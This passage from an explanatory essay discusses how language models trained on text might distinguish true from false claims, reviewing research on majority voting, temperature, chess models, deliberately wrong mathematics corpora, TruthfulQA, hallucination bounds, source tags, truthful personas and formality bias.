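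Such a test would still measure texts, not people. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, warns that a model of old writing may not be a model of its writers' minds. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict and discuss the moral judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those given Talkie's judgements became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral, but the researchers say this doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

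### Could a model of 1900 find relativity?

Patel's essay includes the remark that a model trained on data from 1900 could not have come up with relativity. Levine and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A model trained only on text published by 1900 would have had two results that relativity later explained. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and found no sign of it. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Special relativity explained the first result and general relativity the second. If the model failed to find relativity, it would be missing Einstein's reasoning, not a check against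 the world. The argument from inherited checks covers only the results of tests that people have already made, so this failure would count only against the stronger claim that a model trained on text can go on to theories nobody has written down.

The developer mhla has tried something like this with quantum physics, as described in the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The developer started with a version of GPT-1900 trained on 22 billion tokens of old text and then on physics texts. The model was given observations about the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies, and radioactive decay that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. The developer then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about why the old theory failed.

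In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Red light releases no electrons from most metals however bright it is, while faint ultraviolet light releases some at once. If light were only a wave, a bright enough lamp of any colour should eventually release them. Einstein explained the result in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets whose energy depends on its colour. A model that reaches this idea after reading the observation has done some real reasoning, but the observation came from the prompt. Whoever wrote the prompt also knew which facts would matter and picked them from everything else physicists had measured.

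The rewards are a second source of later knowledge, because whoever decides what counts as good reasoning about the photoelectric effect already knows the correct explanation. The card gives a physics evaluation score of 0.58 and describes this version as an earlier milestone, with a better one to follow. Even a perfect score would show only what a model trained on text can do with new checks and a knowledgeable grader, which is closer to how a physics student learns than to how Einstein worked.

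Talkie's attempts at programming follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Levine and colleagues showed it several Python functions and asked it to write new ones, although no programming language existed in 1930. Given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote one that reverses it by changing a plus sign to a minus. All of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

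GPT-1900 also has a leak, since another card, mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model includes some text from after 1900. That base model's label refers to 22 billion tokens, so it appears to be the one used in the contradiction experiment. The leak matters more here than it did for Talkie's president, because physicists published the quantum explanations in the first years after 1900. The developer has built a separate series of models from a base restricted to text from before 1900, with its physics texts filtered for anachronisms. That series also ends in reinforcement learning, so the marker's knowledge of modern physics can still enter the models.

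## Telling true from false when sources disagree

Textbooks agreed for three decades that human cells have 48 chromosomes, so a model trained on text from that period would have seen no disagreement. On many other questions writers disagree, and the text doesn't mark who is right. Premise 4 requires a learner to favour the claims that passed a check. Counting the sources for each claim can sometimes identify those claims, depending on how the wrong answers arose.

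### Counting independent accounts

Suppose 11 travellers each report whether a certain bridge is standing. Each is right with probability 0.6, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one traveller's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. A reader who knows nothing about the travellers accepts the answer that most of them gave. That answer is right whenever six or more of them are right, which has probability

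$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ travellers are right. With 101 travellers, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published a result of this kind in 1785, in a book on majority decisions. The reader doesn't need labels or knowledge of which travellers are reliable. The state of the bridge affects every report, while each mistake has its own cause, so the effect of the bridge becomes clearer as reports accumulate.

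The majority is less reliable if the travellers copy each other. If all 101 reports are copies of one traveller's report, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, as often as that traveller. If 99 reports are made up of nine copies each of 11 originals, the majority is right 75 percent of the time, although a reader who thought all 99 were independent would expect about 98 percent. Readers can seldom tell from text how many original observations lie behind a claim. A thousand web pages that give lead's melting point as 327 °C may all rely on measurements from a handful of laboratories.

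The travellers must also be right more often than not. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority among 11 is right only 25 percent of the time and the majority among 101 about 2 percent, so adding reports makes the majority less reliable.

When a question has many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if most people are wrong. Suppose 100 people name the year a mill opened. Thirty are right, and the other 70 name so many different years that no wrong year comes up more than ten times. The right year is then the most common answer. But if those 70 people all took the year from a misprinted plaque, the wrong year gets 70 answers and the right year gets 30. False answers are *scattered errors* if they differ from one another and follow no common rule, and *coherent errors* if they agree or follow one consistent rule. Counting answers can still identify the right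 one when there are many scattered errors, but not when coherent errors outnumber the right answers.

### Matching frequencies or choosing the commonest answer

All this assumes that the learner picks the commonest answer, which pretraining does not teach it to do. Suppose 60 percent of pages say the bridge is standing, 40 percent say it has fallen, and the model gives "standing" a probability of $q$. Its average penalty is

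$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$$

This is about 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.67 at $q = 0.6$ and 1.85 at $q = 0.99$. The minimum is at exactly $q = 0.6$, so training rewards a model for giving each answer the probability with which it appears in the text. This is called *frequency matching*. If the model then samples its answers from those probabilities, it answers "standing" 60 percent of the time. On questions like this one, it would be right about as often as a single traveller, however many reports it was trained on.

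Developers can change this without retraining the model by adjusting *temperature*, a setting most systems have. The computer raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the 60/40 split stays as it is. At 0.5 it becomes 69/31, at 0.1 it becomes 98/2, and close to zero the model gives the most common answer almost every time. The majority calculation applies to a model at this near-zero temperature.

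Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether this can make a model better than everyone it learned from. They trained models with 50 million weights to predict the written records of games that people played in 2023 on the chess website Lichess, which rates each player's strength. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The models never received the ratings, a picture of the board or the rules.

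The researchers then had the models play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three strengths, and counted a game as lost if a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above any player in those games.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that only matches frequencies can't outperform the best player on average. It plays a blend of all the players' moves, so its average result is the average of theirs.

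Suppose a game has five kinds of position, each with ten legal moves, one of them best. Each of five players has mastered a different kind and plays at random in the other four, so each finds the best move in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 percent of positions. A model that matches the frequencies of their moves also scores 28 percent, because in every position it gives the best move a probability of 0.28 and each of the nine others 0.08. A model that always chooses the most common move therefore plays perfectly, though none of the players it learned from does.

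The improvement in the real experiment was smaller. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues think that weak players mostly make reasonable moves but blunder at different moments, and that the low temperature removes these blunders.

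The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The stronger group's moves also varied less in common positions. This fits the idea that 1500 players are held back mostly by weaknesses they share, though the researchers measured how varied the moves were, not how often players made the same mistake.

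They add that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, since the low temperature only removes errors. Chess is also a favourable case because players choose their own moves and lose games if they choose badly, while a writer can copy a claim and never find out it was wrong.

### Krestnikov's experiments with wrong mathematics

Lowering the temperature changes how a finished model answers, but pretraining itself might already give true claims more probability than their frequency warrants. One correct rule accounts for every correct solution to a type of problem, but a model has to learn scattered errors one at a time, so a model with limited capacity might learn the rule better than the errors.

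Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics that was half wrong. His main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factorising, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the version with scattered errors, the wrong solution contained a plausible slip at a random step, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the version with coherent errors, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

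He measured the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution, out of the total for the correct solution and every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_i p(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that had learned the mathematics but only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the time. A higher share means that training favoured the correct solution.

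When errors were scattered, models with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a share of 59.0 percent. When errors followed a coherent false rule, the share stayed near 50 percent at every model size. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once and half the solutions were wrong, the shares at 86 million weights were 59.4 percent with scattered errors and 50.1 percent with coherent ones. Training therefore modestly favored correct solutions over scattered errors, but not over consistent false ones.

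Results from smaller models are harder to interpret. On the main corpus with scattered errors, the share was 18.6 percent at 3.5 million weights, 31.6 percent at 12 million and 44.1 percent at 26 million. Krestnikov doesn't take these figures as evidence of a preference for wrong answers, because a model that can't yet do the mathematics also falls below 50 percent. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the training text, where the share should have been 100 percent, his smallest models reached only 64.1 percent and the largest 99.7 percent.

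### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov next varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus an offset, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets in a fixed table applied. Suppose the table pairs a last digit of 3 with an offset of 4. Then 17 × 23, which is 391, becomes 395, and every other problem with a 3 in that place is also wrong by 4. A model can learn this pattern. In other versions, the offset depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, or on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned.

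The table gives the results for models of 474 million weights, tested on problems that weren't in their training text.

| How the wrong answers arose | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From one false rule | 49.9% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the sum of all the numbers | 54.8% |
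| No wrong answers in the training text | 97.2% |

The row for the sum of all the numbers is the most informative. Its errors followed a strict rule, but the models never learned it, so the result was the same as for random errors. The correct answer had an advantage because the models couldn't predict the wrong one. The differences between random errors, one false rule and the one-digit pattern persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion weights.

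The models gave 43.4 percent to the correct answer, about 23 percent to the wrong answer that the false pattern dictated, and the rest to other wrong answers. Counting only those first two answers, the correct one still held 65.1 percent, so its lower overall share does not mean that the models came to believe the false pattern. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the pattern or had only become less confident in the correct answer.

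A separate experiment with a differently constructed error went against the general finding. A single false rule did not do as well as the truth. The correct answer held 55.6 percent in the model with 86 million weights and more than half at every size. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule determine whether a model discounts it.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, made larger claims. It relied on *pair accuracy*, the fraction of problems on which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Models scored 83.1 percent when half of the solutions contained scattered errors.

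Pair accuracy can be high even when a model only matches frequencies, because scattered errors split their probability. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the correct solution and 0.08 to each of five wrong ones. The correct solution beats each wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100 percent, but its share of the probability is 0.4 out of 0.8, exactly what frequency matching predicts. At 86 million weights, pair accuracy on the main corpus was 87.4 percent and the share was 59.0 percent.

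Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims. The first was that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system becomes more complicated. In the smallest models, pair accuracy had risen from 46.6 percent with one false rule to 88.3 percent with ten, but the share of the correct solution fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. He withdrew the second claim, that coherent errors push the correct solution below chance, because the false solutions had been shorter. The third was that the preference appears in models of every size.

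Splitting the errors hurt pair accuracy, but it helps when someone wants one answer. If 59 percent of the answers are correct and the other 41 percent are divided among several wrong ones, the correct answer is easily the most common. When Krestnikov had his 86-million-weight models write out solutions, always choosing the most likely next character, those trained on scattered errors solved 52.8 percent of problems and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5 percent.

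The share of wrong solutions matters much more when the errors all follow the same false rule. The smallest models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. Pair accuracy is a sound measure here because there is only one wrong solution to compare. When errors were scattered, models with 86 million weights still favoured the truth even with four wrong solutions for every right one. The correct solution then received 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent that frequency matching would give.

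In another experiment, Krestnikov added verification steps to problems that followed a coherent false rule, so that the text included a test of the result. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2 to 70.9 percent in the smallest models and from 51.4 to 60.5 percent in the largest. A false rule may be easy to learn until it has to agree with a second calculation, because the model must then also account for the mismatches. But he has not measured the share in this experiment, and pair accuracy has misled him before.

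He makes no claims about the models that companies offer to the public. His largest model was far smaller than these and was trained on less than half of its dataset, and all of his clean measurements come from formal mathematics. He also tried Wikipedia paragraphs with the names changed. The models did not prefer the true paragraphs when he swapped names consistently, and when he swapped them at random, there were too many possible false paragraphs for him to interpret the result.

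If larger models behave similarly, checks can help a text learner indirectly. Chemists' accurate measurements of ethanol's boiling point agree, while their errors vary. The learner favours 78 °C because it is more predictable than the errors. A doctrine that a thousand writers state in the same words is also predictable, so the learner would have no such reason to reject it.

### Misconceptions that people share

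People who share a popular error often agree on its details. Nearly everyone who believes that humans use only a small part of their brains puts the figure at a tenth. If they had made up the claim separately, some would say a third and others a fifth, and the correct answer would more easily outnumber each wrong one.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for people. Many of the models' false answers repeated popular misconceptions.

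The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most other language tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that we should expect this if models learn the false answers from their training text. A larger model is better at predicting what people write, and on these questions people often write something false. Where the misconception is also the most common answer, lowering the temperature would only make the model repeat it more reliably. The researchers chose questions that people get wrong, though, so the 58 percent figure doesn't show how often the models were truthful in general.

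The result came from 2021 models and no longer describes the chatbots that people use. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination cites several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI reported that it was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, and much better after it. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may also have been trained on the answers.

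This supports Lin and colleagues' view that making models larger is a less promising way to improve truthfulness than training them on something other than imitation. It also fits Sutton's remark that people made the knowledge in language models correct after pretraining. But people rating a model's answers can't have corrected every popular misconception one by one. More likely, the ratings taught the model to answer as careful sources do. That is possible only if pretraining had already taught it what those sources say and how to recognise them.

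### A claim that appears only once

Agreement among sources doesn't help when only one document contains the truth. Just after Tjio and Levan published their count of 46 human chromosomes, a learner that went with the answer most sources gave would still have chosen 48. New measurements usually first appear in a single report by the people who made them, and many never appear anywhere else.

Other facts are rare because few people care about them. Researchers at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech use the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, as an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

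Kalai and his co-authors start from the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20 percent. They show that a model should then get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

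The facts that appear once help estimate how many facts are missing from the text. The model won't necessarily get them wrong, since it may have memorised them. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it was the only one about that person, so the remaining text doesn't give their birthday. When someone asks about another person drawn from the same population, there is therefore also about a 20 percent chance that the full text doesn't give their birthday. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

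When a person's date of birth is missing from the training data, the model can only guess, and its guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. It could avoid the error by saying it doesn't know, but pretraining teaches it to write what people write, and obituaries seldom say that the date of birth is unknown.

The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

$$e \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

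Here $e$ is the model's error rate, $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $w$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures how poorly *calibrated* the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because it will make any simple rescaling of the model's probabilities that would lower the penalty.

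With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula sets a minimum error rate of about 18 percent. With one million examples the minimum falls to about 8 percent, and with 1,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no limit. The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and his co-authors expect more errors when these assumptions fail.

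### Objections to the minimum

The researchers say the limit applies only to a *base model*, one that has had no post-training. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make anything up. The researchers blame the errors that survive post-training partly on how developers grade models. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right had a better expected score. If a test deducted nine points for each wrong answer, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90 percent sure.

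A model can also make fewer errors by being badly calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that errors rose roughly in line with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total, halved the errors in some cases. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which reuses their set-up, reports a reduction of up to 40 percent and explains that Miao and Kearns duplicated each chosen fact ten times. The model then produced those facts more often and had less probability left for making things up, although nobody had checked the facts again. In real text, where some statements are false, this method would also make a model more confident in any false statement among the duplicates.

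Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid the problem. Their result depends on the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text, regardless of its calibration. Once a model makes such statements, some of them will almost certainly be false, and more training text alone can't eliminate these errors.

That conclusion assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, an assumption taken from an earlier version of the theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). This is reasonable for birthdays, but Kalai and Vempala distinguish such arbitrary facts from facts that follow from rules. The model that named City 50337 from its distances had never read the answer, and Tshitoyan and colleagues' word vectors ranked materials that no abstract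 had linked to thermoelectricity.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that under this assumption a model could make practically no discoveries. They instead assume a *frontier* of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but does not settle. If each statement on the frontier has one chance in five of being true, a model that draws from it produces on average four false statements for every discovery. A model can improve these odds by keeping to statements that are already nearly certain, but its discoveries are then less surprising.

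They tested their theory by training models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA that would have particular effects. They counted a discovery when a model reproduced a result that appeared only after its knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared once led to more discoveries in both model families they tried. The theory explains this with the same reasoning as the birthday result. When many facts appear only once in a text, many others exist that the text doesn't include, so a well-calibrated model assigns more probability to statements it has never read, and some of those are true.

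Another limitation, which matters most for inherited checks, is that the framework has no notion of truth apart from the text, as Das and Srivastava point out. It counts anything the source of the training text could contain as a fact and anything else as a hallucination. Suppose a woman was born on 12 March but her only obituary gives 21 March. By this standard, a model that repeats 21 March has made no error, while a model that answers 12 March has made one.

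## Telling checked from unchecked claims by who wrote them and how

If an obituary is the only text that gives a woman's birthday, a learner can't compare the date with other texts, but it can consider where the obituary appeared. A parish newsletter that got other dates right deserves more trust than one that got them wrong, even about a date no other text mentions. If a text learner can reason this way, premise 4 could hold for some claims that appear only once.

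### Ten claims and an eleventh

Suppose a learner has read two old local newspapers, the Courier and the Gazette. Each makes ten claims that other texts also cover, such as who was mayor in a given year or when the river flooded. Nine of the Courier's claims match the other texts, but only three of the Gazette's do. The Courier also dates the opening of a footbridge to 1871, while the Gazette dates it to 1874. No other text mentions the bridge, so counting sources produces a tie.

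An old rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's estimates the chance that a source's next claim is right:

$$\frac{\text{matches} + 1}{\text{comparisons} + 2}$$

Adding 1 to the number of matches and 2 to the total gives an unknown source an even chance and keeps a source with ten matches out of ten below 100 percent. The Courier gets 10/12, or 83 percent, and the Gazette gets 4/12, or 33 percent.

The two newspapers can't both be right about the bridge. If they err independently and never give the same wrong year, the chance that the Courier is right and the Gazette wrong is 0.83 × 0.67, or about 0.56. The chance of the reverse is about 0.06, and the chance that both are wrong is about 0.11. Dividing each by their total of 0.72 gives a probability of 77 percent for 1871, 8 percent for 1874, and 15 percent for some other year.

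The learner has no direct evidence that anyone checked the bridge's date. But the Courier's editors may have routinely compared dates with the council minutes, which would explain the nine matches. If they did, they probably checked the bridge's date too.

This inference can fail if the other texts all copied a faulty town history, because the Courier's score then measures its agreement with that history. It can also fail if the eleventh claim is of a different kind from the first ten. An advertisement for a tonic may give the right price, address and opening hours but be wrong that the tonic cures gout.

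A person can compare the two newspapers side by side, but a model in pretraining usually can't. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy on which recent models did poorly, notes that language models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject. A model would therefore have to learn each source's track record from documents it saw at different times and store it in its weights.

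### Learning to trust a tag

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model can do this, at least on a small scale. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition linked an alias to a name and began with one of two random six-character strings, or tags, which represented two sources.

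The experiment used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 people. In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers, so one might link abc to Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

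In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people, some with each tag. When the researchers then asked it about those people, it answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The gap was small, but it persisted over 20 repetitions with new random strings.

The penalty during training was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well. The only difference was how much it used each kind to answer questions, and premise 4 requires a difference of this kind.

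Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less reliable. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether a definition fit the answers. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions tagged reliable more than right definitions tagged unreliable, even though the first-stage answers contradicted the wrong ones. A model can thus accept the occasional errors of a usually reliable source despite contrary evidence.

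It is unclear how the effect arises, but the evidence favors the idea that the tag affects learning itself. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag changed the weights in a direction closer to the one that would also help the model answer questions about that person. The model probably doesn't answer by recalling which tag each definition had, because a linear probe could not recover the tag from its activations in the main experiment.

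The researchers could not explain one conflicting result. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The reliable tag gave better results when they merged the two stages, however. The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. It grew with model size and became noticeable at about a billion weights, so it might be stronger in today's much larger models. But all the data were artificial, and the researchers left open whether the effect occurs with ordinary training text.

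### What a label on the source can do

A label can also affect how much a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies that included details such as people's birth dates, universities and employers. They measured how many bits of this information a model stored per weight. Models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 after 100 exposures.

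Next, they mixed in junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. The junk consisted of biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most never came up and few came up twice. The table compares each result with training on 100 exposures without junk.

| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Reduction in useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Useful text and junk | 100 | up to 20 times |
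| Useful text and junk | 300 | 3 times |
| Useful text and junk | 600 | 1.5 times |
| Useful text and junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times |
| Useful text and highly repetitive junk | 100 | none |
| Useful text with a marker, and junk | 100 | 2 times |
| Useful text with a marker, and junk | 300 | none |

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learns from the text alone that the facts after the marker are worth storing.

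Facts are "worth storing" here if they will come up again. The researchers invented both the junk biographies and the useful ones, so neither set was truer than the other. By this measure, a rumour repeated on thousands of pages would be worth storing, but a weather station's accurate readings would not, because each appears only once. The experiment therefore shows that a model can sort sources by how useful they are for predicting other text. This would become a preference for checked claims only if those were the claims that other texts repeat.

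*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) later tested real web addresses. Each document's address came before its text during pretraining, except in the last tenth, when the addresses were left out so that the model would also work without them. Models trained this way needed less data to reach the same performance. The researchers also tried replacing the addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded partly from this that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents by source. This fits Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that a random string can be enough.

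*MAPLE* (2026) looked at news text and questions whose right answer depends on location, and found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping such information in pretraining. A web address often identifies the outlet and the country, and developers lose both when they reduce a collection to plain text. Neither study measured whether a model trained with addresses prefers accurate outlets, but they make it plausible that it could.

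### Truthful writers as a group

Without addresses, a model has to infer the kind of source from the writing itself. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that it does this by grouping writers. No writer is right about everything, but those who are right about vaccines may resemble those who are right about the climate, in their style or in their other claims. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a *truthful persona*. A model that recognises the group can apply what it has learned about one member to another.

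They tested this on Alpaca, a 2023 conversational model, using the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions. A linear probe using only the model's activations while it processed a question could predict better than chance whether the coming answer would be true. It scored about 65 percent on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The wording of the question had apparently already inclined the model to write like a careful or a careless writer.

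Then they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others on different subjects. An automatic judge rated 39 percent of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74 percent after. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the figure to 10 percent. Human judges put the three figures at 32, 58 and 7 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so the gain didn't come from practice at answering. About 160 examples worked as well as 650.

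So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model the facts it needed for the other questions, which supports the suggestion that post-training makes a model answer as careful sources do. But a simpler explanation for part of the gain is that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can do well by learning to answer "no". On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, true answers rose only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error.

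To test whether the grouping of writers matters, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. The equations came from labelled "writers", some of whom used the true meanings far more often than others.

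When one group of writers was truthful about all the symbols, a model that had seen a new writer be truthful about three symbols gave a fourth its true meaning in that writer's equations. This no longer worked when the researchers removed the group, so that each of the original writers was right about different symbols. The model then gave the fourth symbol its false meaning even for the most truthful new writer, because the most similar original writer had been wrong about that symbol.

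Probes also showed that the models computed both answers whichever writer they were imitating. Even when a model imitated the least truthful writer, a probe could read off the true answer 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the answer to an unrelated problem. A model can therefore compute a true answer and produce a false one because of the writer it is imitating, as when a model continues the careless typist's page with "372".

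This is evidence that models can use a group of truthful writers, but it doesn't identify the features that define the group. The arithmetic models had a label for each writer, which ordinary text doesn't supply. Joshi and colleagues accept that the features might be superficial and only correlate with truthful text.

### How false statements keep company

A model might not need stylistic clues. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to include a later claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can predict the second better, so pretraining rewards it for keeping track of whether a page has been true so far.

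The size of the reward is easy to work out in a simplified case. Each text contains two statements, which are both correct with probability $\rho$ and otherwise both end in random words. A model that has memorised the correct endings, but doesn't track which kind of text it is reading, pays an extra penalty on the second statement. When there are very many possible endings, the extra is

$$-\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

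bits. This comes to 1 bit if half the texts are correct, and 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. Tracking truth pays most in a library that is half wrong, and pays nothing in a library without errors.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained tiny models on such texts, 99 percent of which were correct. The models memorised the correct endings within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe on their activations could suddenly distinguish correct first statements from incorrect ones. Around the same time, the models became less confident in the memorised ending of the second statement if the first was wrong. They had compared the first statement with what they had memorised and adjusted their predictions for the second, much as the learner did with the two newspapers.

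Llama 3 8B, a larger model from 2024, behaves similarly. The probability it gave to the correct last word of a sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers adjusted its activations in the direction that separates true from false statements, the probability tended to rise again. They don't claim that it works by the same mechanism as the smaller model.

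Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled 2.09 percent of more than 71,000 events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the article says an event took place, so an accurate report that a strike was called off contains a "false" event. The clustering may therefore come more from articles about cancelled plans than from unreliable journalists.

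Also, "true" in the tiny models means the ending that appears most often in the training text. If most pages repeated the same false ending, the same training would produce a signal that marked the true ending as false.

### Formal style

All of these methods rely on features that tend to accompany accuracy, and a model may learn to follow those features even when the text is inaccurate. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of details, such as birth dates and employers. They wrote the two sets in different styles, for example those of a newspaper and a novel. Each set appeared in five versions, so neither was more frequent.

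The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on these texts and measured how often it assigned higher probability to the details from one style than to those from the other. A score of 50 means no preference.

| Style, compared with | Average score for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper, novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report, novel | 61.8 |
| Newspaper, social media | 60.7 |
| Good spelling, poor spelling | 59.5 |
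| Scientific report, social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper, scientific report | 50.3 |
| Social media, novel | 50.2 |

The preference was strongest for birth dates, where models favored the newspaper over the novel 80 percent of the time. It appeared in both Chinese and English models, and it grew with model size in the Pythia family. It also held when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

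The people didn't exist, so nobody had checked either set of details, and only the style made the difference. In real text, the preference is probably useful on balance. A newspaper's editors check dates more often than novelists do, and a careless speller may be careless with facts. But formal style is easy to copy. The preprints on bixonimania were formal, retracted papers are as formal as sound ones, and chatbots write formal prose whether or not anyone has checked the content.

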